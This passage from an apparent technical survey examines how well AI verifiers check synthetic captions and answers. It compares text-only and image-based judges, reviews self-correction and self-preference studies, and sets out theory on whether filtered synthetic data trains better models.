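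The judges mostly chose the more detailed answer. On one test set, their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when that answer was wrong. Yet a model that chose the wrong answer could often answer the question correctly when asked directly, so it could read the image but did not use it to judge. Zou and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 9.8% by having the judge first use the image to correct both answers, then compare the originals with the corrected text. Like Kumar's final design, this separates looking at the image from judging the text, but the judge still has the image.

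### Judging from text

Most text-only verifiers can be made stricter or more lenient in some form, and Kumar's two prompts are the extremes. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of intermediate settings in *CasualSynth*. Their generator turns structured records, such as simulated readings from patient monitors, into prose. For the parts that a program cannot check by matching values, an inference model scores how clearly the prose states each recorded fact. The pipeline accepts prose that reaches a threshold score and sends back the rest with a description of the problem.

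The next table compares the verifier's decisions with human judgments of 500 samples. Precision is the share of accepted samples that were correct, and recall is the share of correct samples that the verifier accepted. A reinforced error is an accepted final text with a factual error that a person noticed but the verifier did not detect.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Reinforced errors | Accuracy of the final data |
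|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 87.1% | 99.2% | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.80 | 92.6% | 97.8% | 4.1% | 95.4% |
| 0.85 | 96.1% | 96.3% | 1.8% | 99.1% |
| 0.90 | 98.5% | 90.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |
| 0.95 | 99.8% | 78.2% | 0.8% | 94.3% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 cuts reinforced errors by more than three quarters. Above 0.85, the verifier becomes more precise, but the final data gets worse because the verifier also rejects more correct texts and the generator introduces errors when it rewrites them. A pipeline that discards failed samples would avoid these errors but lose 22% of its correct samples at the highest threshold.

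These results are close to the best case for a text-only check. The record contains every fact the prose has to state, because the generator had no image and no other source. A developer also has to collect human judgments for each new kind of text to tune the threshold.

Comparing short answers is easier still. *VisionThink* (2025) describes a text-only judge that receives a question, the reference answer and a model's answer, and replies with 1 or 0. A review of 1,000 of its decisions found no mistakes, which puts the true error rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The paper also reports that text models judged more accurately than vision-language models and hallucinated less, which supports hiding the image when a reliable reference answer exists. The result is weak evidence about checking a 200-word caption, because the verifier must find the claims before comparing them.

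### The same verifier with and without the image

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) includes an experiment that varies only what the verifier receives. Five vision-language models answered potentially harmful questions, such as "Should I jump in front of this?" with a picture of a train. Two judges, acting as verifiers, rated the safety of 400 answers, with or without the image and with or without a reference answer written by people. The reference answer serves as an annotation because a judge without the image can learn from it what "this" is.

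| Judge | Evidence | Unsafe answers missed | Flagged answers that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Neither | 72% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Image | 68% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Reference | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Both | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | Neither | 76% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | Image | 66% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | Both | 30% | 30% |

Hiding the image from a judge that had the reference answer did not make it more reliable overall. Gemini 3 Flash missed about as many unsafe answers either way and raised more false alarms without the image. GPT-4o missed 40% of unsafe answers without the image and 30% with it, at almost the same precision. Seeing the reference answer helped both judges catch unsafe answers far more than seeing the image did.

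Only about one answer in ten was unsafe, so a difference of 3 points is roughly one answer. Rating safety also differs from checking whether a caption is true. GPT-4o had low precision with the reference because it marked down safe but curt answers, such as a plain "no", for being less detailed than the reference answers. The same problem would affect a filter.

Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, tested verifiers on drawings made with TikZ, a language that describes diagrams in code. A generator edited the code to follow an instruction, such as removing a shark's teeth. The verifier judged the edit from the code before and after, from the two rendered images, or from both. People rated the results, and only a perfect edit counted as correct. The code fully determines the picture, so a verifier given only the code has all the information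 in the images.

Each cell below gives the share of accepted edits that were wrong, followed by the share of correct edits that the verifier rejected.

| Verifier and generator | Code only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash checking its own edits | 32% / 3% | 24% / 18% | 29% / 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash checking Qwen3-VL-30B | 47% / 6% | 33% / 8% | 31% / 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B checking its own edits | 70% / 5% | 68% / 22% | 72% / 10% |

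Gemini 3 Flash let through a larger share of errors when it had only the code. The form of the evidence made little difference for Qwen3-VL-30B, and most of the edits it accepted were wrong. The comparison is inexact because each verifier judged edits from its own series of attempts, and Reux and colleagues report each verifier's results at the acceptance threshold that suited it best.

Drawing code is unusually hard to interpret. Given the code for the shark, GPT-4 described an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 described a seagull. A list such as "two cups, one kettle" is much easier to understand, so the result doesn't show how well models handle ordinary annotations. It does show that complete information in text form helps only if the verifier can interpret it.

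Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, separate reading the evidence from drawing a conclusion. In one of their puzzles, an object sits under one of three cups, which then change places. The verifier receives two accounts of where the object was at each step, both with the same start and end, and picks the one that fits the video. Each pair of accounts comes with two videos, one matching each account. The verifier succeeds only if it is right about both, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

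Four vision-language models that answered without writing out their reasoning succeeded in 2–9% of cases, because they usually gave the same answer for both videos. When a text list of the events replaced the frames, the models still had to work out where the object went, and success rose only to 10–12.5%. When the text stated the object's position after every event, all four models reached 100%.

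This suggests that, for annotation-only checks, a recorded relation such as "the cup is left of the kettle" is more useful to a language model than two sets of box coordinates that it must derive the relation from. A program can derive the relation first and pass it to the model as a sentence.

Having the models write out their reasoning before answering also helped, even when they could see the video frames. Three of them then succeeded in 100%, 90% and 70% of cases, while the fourth rose from about 2% to 25%, no better than random guessing. On real videos, where the model first has to find the relevant event, writing out the reasoning brought no significant gain, and it lowered two models' accuracy by about 23 points when the wrong statement denied that the event had happened.

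### The errors that image-based verifiers miss

The case for hiding the image is stronger if verifiers that see it are often wrong. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect. Most of the sentences came from captions written by vision-language models. Other models then scored each sentence against its image. In the table, 100 means that a verifier always scores correct sentences above incorrect ones, and 50 is what random scoring would achieve.

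| Verifier | Captions by ShareGPT | By Llama-4 | By GPT-4o | By GPT-5 | By Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 80.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |

Stronger generators make fewer errors, but their errors are harder to detect. ShareGPT, an older captioner, made a mistake in 26.6% of its sentences, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. No verifier in the study scored above 62.2 on the captions by Gemini 3 Pro.

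The models were also poor judges of their own captions. Llama-4 scored 59.9 when judging its own captions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.4 and 83.0 on the same captions. This could be because Llama-4 repeated its own misreadings or because it favored its own writing style.

Verifiers had the most trouble with errors in counts and in the direction an object faces. They also gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not these were correct. A weak verifier can still clean a dataset if the developer is willing to discard most of it. Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, and 5.0% of the GPT-4o sentences they kept were wrong.

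Weng and Huang similarly found, using 400 real videos, that accuracy depended on the kind of error. One verifier, InternVL3.5-38B, chose correctly 82% of the time when the wrong statement denied that an event had happened. When the wrong statement kept the event but changed a detail, it chose correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. It also scored 67% on the denials without any video, so part of its success on them came from the wording.

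Generators mostly make the kind of error that this verifier missed. Of 100 wrong answers from another model, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied that the event happened. A developer who tests a verifier on obvious errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will filter real data.

### Errors that leave no trace in the text

Where the annotations do not cover a claim, a text-only verifier can rely only on the wording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, created errors that such a verifier cannot find. One model changed details in the corrected captions of 1,000 images, which averaged more than 200 words. GPT-5.2, without the image or any annotations, could then detect changes that contradicted the rest of the caption or common sense. The pipeline removed these changes and gave the first model the clues that had exposed them, repeating the process for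 two rounds in total.

The remaining errors are false details that fit the scene. If a caption of a kitchen says "a blue kettle" and the kettle is green, nothing else in the caption has to conflict with it. These errors involve numbers, colours, materials, positions, written words and several other kinds of detail.

Plausibility can even mislead a verifier. When Saito and colleagues paired captions with random images, Llama-4 rated the incorrect sentences as more likely than the correct ones. A text-only verifier may therefore favour errors if it fills gaps in the annotations with what usually appears in similar scenes.

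Removing the errors that GPT-5.2 could find from the text alone also made the task harder for verifiers that saw the image. With the image, GPT-5.2 found 75% of the wrong words before this filtering and 53% after it, and Qwen3-VL-8B found 71% before and 47% after. Verifiers with the image may therefore rely partly on clues in the text, although the remaining errors may also be harder to see.

Wang and colleagues also tested models on real errors that people had marked in captions by Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the share of wrong words that two verifiers found when given the image.

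| Kind of error | Gemini 3.1 Pro, inserted errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro, real errors | GPT-5.4, inserted errors | GPT-5.4, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 87% | 37% | 86% | 26% |
| Colour | 73% | 11% | 70% | 7% |
| Object category | 63% | 17% | 58% | 11% |
| Shape | 62% | 21% | 57% | 11% |
| Position | 62% | 13% | 56% | 12% |
| Number | 59% | 17% | 63% | 13% |
| Material | 57% | 22% | 63% | 9% |

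On the real errors, only 16% of the words that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked as wrong were in fact wrong. Marking the exact words is harder than accepting or rejecting a caption, and these models date from early 2026, so a current model used as a filter may do better. Still, the gap between results on inserted and real errors is a reason to be cautious about tests that use only inserted ones.

Position errors were the most common real errors, and image-based verifiers found few of them. Boxes record both positions and counts, so an annotation-only check with accurate, complete boxes could catch many errors that these verifiers miss. Colour shows the largest gap between inserted and real errors, but the check would seldom help with it because few annotators record colour.

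## How well language models check their own work

Some pipelines use the same model to write text and to check it. In *Text-VQA Aug*, one model writes questions and then marks them, and in MOZAIC, Claude Sonnet 5.5 compares its own rewritten paragraph with sentences that have already passed a check. How reliable such a check is depends mainly on what the model can compare the text with. A model relying only on its own knowledge often accepts its own mistakes and sometimes rejects its own correct answers. A trustworthy reference makes checking much easier, although a model can still misread one that is long or unusual.

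### Judging, comparing and correcting

Research on models that check their own work covers three tasks, which differ in what the model receives and what it has to produce.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judging without a reference | A question and an answer | Decide from its own knowledge and reasoning whether the answer is right |
| Judging against a reference | The same, plus a correct answer, a document or annotations | Decide whether the answer agrees with the reference |
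| Correcting | An answer, sometimes with feedback | Write a better answer, or keep the old one if it is right |

An annotation-only check judges generated text using the annotations as a reference. A pipeline that sends rejected text back to the generator also relies on the generator to correct it.

The names of methods can hide these differences. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term self-verification for a method in which the model receives its own answer, supporting documents and the dataset's correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions, the model hallucinated 11% of its answers with this method, the same share as when a model received supporting documents and reasoned step by step before answering. The experiment does not show that a model can find its own errors, because the prompt contained the right answer.

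### Self-correction in 2023 and 2024

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise their own answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then used the feedback to answer again. In one version of the test, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process once they matched. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

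The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require several facts (HotpotQA).

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct answers used to stop | Revised twice, without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
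| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Checking against the correct answers kept the models from changing answers that were already right. Without this check, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. On multiple-choice questions, each answer the check rejected also left the models fewer options to choose from.

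Other wordings of the feedback prompt did not help. GPT-4-Turbo began at 91.5% on GSM8K and ended between 90% and 91% after two rounds with each of three prompts. These tests used 200 questions, so the smallest drop was a single question.

Some earlier reports of successful self-correction compared it with a poor first attempt. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing a given list of words. The original study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt and got 81.8% on the first attempt. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

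*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) studies puzzles whose solutions a program can check perfectly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem described in unfamiliar words. GPT-4 attempted 100 examples of each, and either GPT-4 or a program checked its solutions for up to 15 rounds.

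| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks, with feedback | Program checks, feedback is only "wrong" | Program checks 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Most of the improvement came from having several attempts and a reliable check. Fifteen fresh attempts by GPT-4, with no feedback on the earlier ones, did about as well as revision. More detailed feedback from the program made little difference except in Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

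Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's verdicts separately. Their counts show what would have happened if GPT-4 had only filtered the solutions, without trying to improve them.

| Puzzle | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Errors before filtering | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 74.9% | 28.2% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 76.4% | 83.3% |
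| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 69.0% | 32.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.4% | 40.0% |

For graph colouring, filtering solutions by GPT-4's verdicts would have made the data worse, because GPT-4 accepted 6.5% of wrong solutions but only 4.2% of correct ones. For Mystery Blocksworld, filtering would have kept only 3 of 103 correct solutions. But for Game of 24, GPT-4 would have been a useful filter, although its attempts at self-correction lowered accuracy.

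One reason for this difference is that the self-correction test used harder Game of 24 puzzles, on which only 5% of first attempts were right. With the same false accept and false reject rates, 71% of the accepted solutions to such puzzles would be wrong. A verifier that works well on the output of a fairly good generator may therefore be of little use on problems the generator almost always gets wrong.

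*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model improving its best first answers through prompting alone, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. Models could generally revise an answer when they received reliable feedback, but they had trouble producing that feedback themselves.

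Self-correction worked better with outside information, such as the result of running code. Training a model to give feedback also helped, but many of these projects used more than 100,000 training examples. According to the review, the tasks that needed neither include those whose answers split into separate parts. For example, a list of politicians born in New York can be checked by asking a simple question about where each person was born.

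A caption also contains separate claims, which is one reason to check them individually. But a model cannot answer "Is the kettle green?" from general knowledge, so it still needs the image or the annotations.

### The generation-verification gap

Checking is often easier than producing, but by how much depends on the task. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the difference by filtering a generator's answers and comparing their accuracy before and after:

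**generation-verification gap = accuracy of the filtered answers − accuracy of all answers**

A positive gap means that the verifier improves the selection. In the invented case where filtering reduces the error share from 20% to 7.7%, the gap is 12.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it. Here that would be 12.3 out of a possible 20 points, or 61%. (They calculate both measures for each question and then average them.)

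In the main experiments, each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged them itself. The next table compares results on trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles for two sizes of Qwen-2. The trivia figures are for the better of two filtering rules.

| Model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
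| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model needs the same fact to check a trivia answer as to produce it, so checking doesn't help if the model never learned the fact. By contrast, the rules of Sudoku are known, and a verifier can test every row and column of a solution. However, only the largest models gained from checking their Sudoku solutions, which suggests that applying even simple rules takes a certain level of reasoning ability.

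Annotations can turn a problem that depends on knowing a fact, as in trivia, into one that the model can check from the information given, as in Sudoku. A text-only model cannot know how many cups were in a kitchen, but if the annotations list two, it can compare that number with the caption. How well this works depends on how accurately the model reads and compares the annotations and caption, and on whether the annotations are right.

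In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to judge statements about the facts before they could produce the facts. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to judge statements faded more slowly than their ability to produce the facts.

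Newer commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it rejected its own wrong scores as often as altered ones, discarding the scores it rejected would reduce the share of wrong scores from 50% to 13%.

That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the experimenters chose the altered scores, whereas a model's own wrong answers are ones it already rated as likely. The choice of wrong answer mattered in Davidson and colleagues' test with music charts, where models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. Song and colleagues used answers that the models had written, which may be one reason they found almost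 no gap on trivia. Their models were also older and had not been through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Giving the 2026 models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve their overall accuracy at recalling or judging these facts. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Longer reasoning cannot supply a basketball score that the model never learned, but it might help a verifier work through a long list of annotations.

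### Reasoning models as verifiers

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models check difficult mathematics, where reasoning matters more than recall. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent competition problems. Mathematicians labelled each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect. These three models and others then judged the steps without seeing the official solutions.

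GPT-5 was the best verifier, with an average accuracy of 86.5% across correct and incorrect steps. The table shows how four other models performed on each kind of step. The figures are calculated from two averages that Pandit and colleagues report.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
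| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |

The weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. GPT-4 did the opposite with graph colouring, where it rejected nearly all correct solutions. A weak verifier may be far too lenient on one task and far too strict on another, so a developer needs to measure both kinds of mistake.

Increasing gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from lowest to highest raised its combined score for the two kinds of step from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement. Repeating a check averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

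Each of the three generators also judged its own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the other two models'. Its errors may have been harder to find, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. However, Gemini also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's, which could indicate favouritism.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, because on most problems a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this standard is easy to meet. If 70% of the steps are correct, a verifier that accepts every step is right 70% of the time without finding any errors. A verifier exceeds 70% if it rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones.

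### Judges that resemble the generator

A model may also prefer its own writing, whether or not the content is right. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, from 2024, tested three language models and found that they rated their own texts higher than texts by people or other models, even where human readers considered the texts equally good. The models could also pick out their own texts more often than chance. When further training strengthened or weakened this ability, the preference changed in proportion.

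Using a different model does not fully solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

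Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

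Goel and colleagues found that across 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. Bugaud found an average error correlation of 0.53 between families of vision-language models, which suggests that they share mistakes too.

The overlap between models' errors varies in size. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each more than 90% accurate on stock prices, failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. If each model fails on 10% of questions, independent errors would coincide on 1% of them. If the errors coincided on 2% instead, the correlation would be only about 0.11, and a verifier would miss 20% of the generator's errors rather than 10%.

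*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares three verifiers: the generator itself, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. It measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is close to the generation-verification gap.

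Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and generally largest when a model from another family verified them. Stronger models were better verifiers overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family. Even across families, gains were smaller when the two models wrote similar solutions.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have less to gain from checking themselves because they already do so while answering. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Errors that remain after a model has checked its work are likely to be ones it cannot easily detect.

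The comparison probably overstates the benefit of using a verifier from another family. When a strong model checks its own answers, few are wrong, so accuracy has little room to rise. When it checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which make more errors, and those errors are easier to find. A fairer test would keep the same generator and compare equally able verifiers from inside and outside its family. Song and colleagues kept the generator fixed in one experiment and found that more capable verifiers produced larger gaps, so coming from another family is not reason enough to choose a much weaker verifier.

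### Judging with a reference answer

A correct reference can reduce how much a judge needs to know and how much personal preference affects its judgment. Earlier examples are the Japanese safety experiment, where a reference answer helped both judges catch more unsafe answers, and *VisionThink*, where short answers were marked almost without error.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues show the benefit of a good reference, but they treated the reference as correct and so did not measure the harm from a bad one. If the judge always follows the reference, a wrong reference does the same damage as a wrong annotation. In a pipeline that retries failed samples, the generator may also have to abandon a correct answer. GPT-3.5's results on CommonSenseQA show how easily a model can do this.

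A judge could instead overrule references that seem wrong. Suppose 2% of references are wrong, and the judge overrules half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. In 1,000 samples, it would rightly overrule 10 references and wrongly overrule 49. If fewer than 9.1% of the references were wrong, this judge would make fewer mistakes by always following them.

A text-only judge is especially ill-suited to overrule image annotations. If the annotations list a horse in a kitchen, the judge can identify this as unusual but can't check whether it is false. Rejecting such samples would remove some labelling errors, but also genuine pictures of rare scenes. A pipeline could instead have the judge flag doubtful annotations separately from its verdict, and send those samples to a person or to a verifier that can see the image.

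### What carries over to annotation-only checks

When the annotations cover a claim, the verifier has the outside information that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, so the failures of self-correction without feedback do not apply directly. The verifier's similarity to the generator also matters less, because the check does not rely on either model's interpretation of the photograph.

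The graph-colouring result is relevant because checking a long caption against dozens of boxes and attributes is a similar kind of task. GPT-4 had a complete list of the connections and only had to compare the colours at both ends of each one, but it rejected 95.8% of correct solutions, and its explanations referred to connections that did not exist. Newer models are likely to do better, but a short program made no mistakes on the colourings, which is another reason to have a program check numbers and positions.

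When the annotations don't cover a claim, the result depends on the verifier's instructions. The prompt "Is this caption correct?" encourages the model to judge the colour of the cups by what seems likely. The model is then judging without a reference, so the findings on self-preference and similar mistakes apply in full. Instructing the model to check whether any annotation contradicts the caption gives it less reason to guess. The pipeline can then apply the lenient or the strict rule to claims the annotations don't cover.

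Rationales need more caution, because the verifier usually has to judge on its own whether a conclusion follows from the facts. A verifier that reasons like the generator may accept its weak arguments. Using a capable model from another family is a sensible precaution, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 checks its own paragraph in MOZAIC's final review, but this risk is lower there because the model can compare the paragraph with the approved sentences. It could still miss a change it made to their wording, such as "may be artificial" becoming "is artificial". A second model could repeat the comparison on a sample of paragraphs to measure how often it misses such changes.

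When text fails the check, the experiments by Stechly and colleagues suggest generating new text before building an elaborate feedback system. But those experiments used a perfect verifier, and each new attempt is another chance for an imperfect one to accept an error. Text that has passed should stay as it is unless the pipeline also checks the new version, because the models tested by Huang and colleagues often replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

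## Whether checked data trains better models

Removing errors from a dataset may not improve the model trained on it, because filtering also shrinks the dataset and changes its mix of images and questions, and either effect can cancel the benefit. Theory gives some idea of how accurate a filter has to be. Many of the experiments concern mathematics or code, and those with images mostly use a verifier with access to the image.

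### How accurate a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study when filtering prevents model collapse, by which they mean that a model trained on synthetic data does worse than the generator that produced the data. In their simplest case, a generator sorts points into two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ. Given unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the surviving labels becomes perfectly accurate if

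**p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)**

If p is above this threshold, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth.

φ is one minus the false reject rate, and ψ is the false accept rate, so the condition requires more correct samples than wrong ones to pass the filter. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. An image-based check that accepts 30% of wrong samples and rejects 10% of correct ones, as in the earlier invented case, raises it to 75%. An annotation-only check that accepts 52.5% of wrong samples and rejects 5% of correct ones raises it to 64%.

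By this standard, a generator that gets one sample in five wrong needs no filter. But the result treats errors as random noise that averages out in a large dataset, whereas errors that come from annotations follow patterns. Suppose annotators labelled every scooter "motorcycle", while the generator, working from the images, writes "scooter" 60% of the time. Without a filter, the correct word is more common. An annotation-only check discards every "scooter" and keeps every "motorcycle", so the model learns the wrong word. The condition therefore has to hold for each kind of content, not just for the dataset as a whole.

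Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a linear algebra problem. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which a program can compute exactly. It predicted about 20% of them to within 1%. This model, the generator, then labelled millions of new matrices, and a program kept all the correct answers and a chosen share of the wrong ones. Without any filtering, a new model trained on 10 million of these samples, 50 times the original training set, did worse than the generator. With perfect filtering, accuracy nearly doubled. New models overtook the generator once the filter removed roughly half of the wrong answers.

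The generator could not have done this filtering using its own confidence. When it proposed 50 answers for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the answer it rated most likely was correct for only 19.2%.

Another of their experiments has the same form as an annotation-only check, although it involves no images. Llama-2-7B was trained on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then used to summarise all the articles. A program scored each generated summary by the words it shared with the human one, without using the article. A model trained on the best-scoring eighth of the generated summaries did better than a model trained on all the human summaries. However, the final test used the same word-overlap score, so the filter selected for what the test measured. An annotation-only check may look similarly good on a benchmark whose answers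 come from the same kind of annotations.

The experiment also tested filters that did not use the human summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it selected the summaries most predictable to it, the results were no better than with random selection. Llama-2's selections worked better, possibly because they were easier for Llama-2 to learn. A verifier's skill at the task therefore does not reliably predict how well it filters data.

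### Repeated rounds of training

Some pipelines train a model on filtered data, use it to generate more, and repeat. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this process for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of coefficients from noisy data. Their verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point if the point lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. After one round, the model's expected squared error has three parts:

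**error = synthetic variance + verification variance + (verification bias)²**

The synthetic variance is noise from the generated sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The verification variance is the remaining uncertainty from the original model, which was trained on limited real data. Filtering reduces this variance by removing points that fit the verifier's estimate poorly. The verification bias comes from errors in that estimate, which pull the model away from the truth.

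Filtering helps if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias, so the same verifier can help a weak model and harm a good one. Suppose filtering cuts the variance by 40% and adds a squared bias of 2, and the synthetic sample is large enough that its noise is negligible. If a model's squared error is all variance, an error of 10 falls to 8, but an error of 4 rises to 4.4.

Over many rounds of training, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, wherever it started. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the result. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first and then get worse.

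Yi and colleagues illustrated this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 of the 60,000 images. The verifier had trained on all 60,000 and an equal number of synthetic images. In each round, they kept the 10% of new images that the verifier rated most realistic for each digit and retrained the generator on them. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike.

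After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all the real images. Most of the improvement came in the first 15 rounds. Without the verifier, the images got much worse. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and the weakest could make the generator worse. On a second measure, based on how well the generator models the real images, progress could reverse after about 10 rounds. Filtering worked because the verifier had learned from 60,000 images and the generator from 500.

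In an annotation-only check, the annotations supply this extra information. If the theory carries over to captions, repeated rounds would draw a model towards the annotators' categories, including their mistakes. If nobody annotated colours, the model would learn not to mention them under the strict rule for uncovered claims. The lenient rule would not influence what the model says about colours, so colour errors could build up as they do in unfiltered retraining. These effects matter most for pipelines with several rounds, such as the one behind OmniVL-Guard.

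### Strict filters and lost samples

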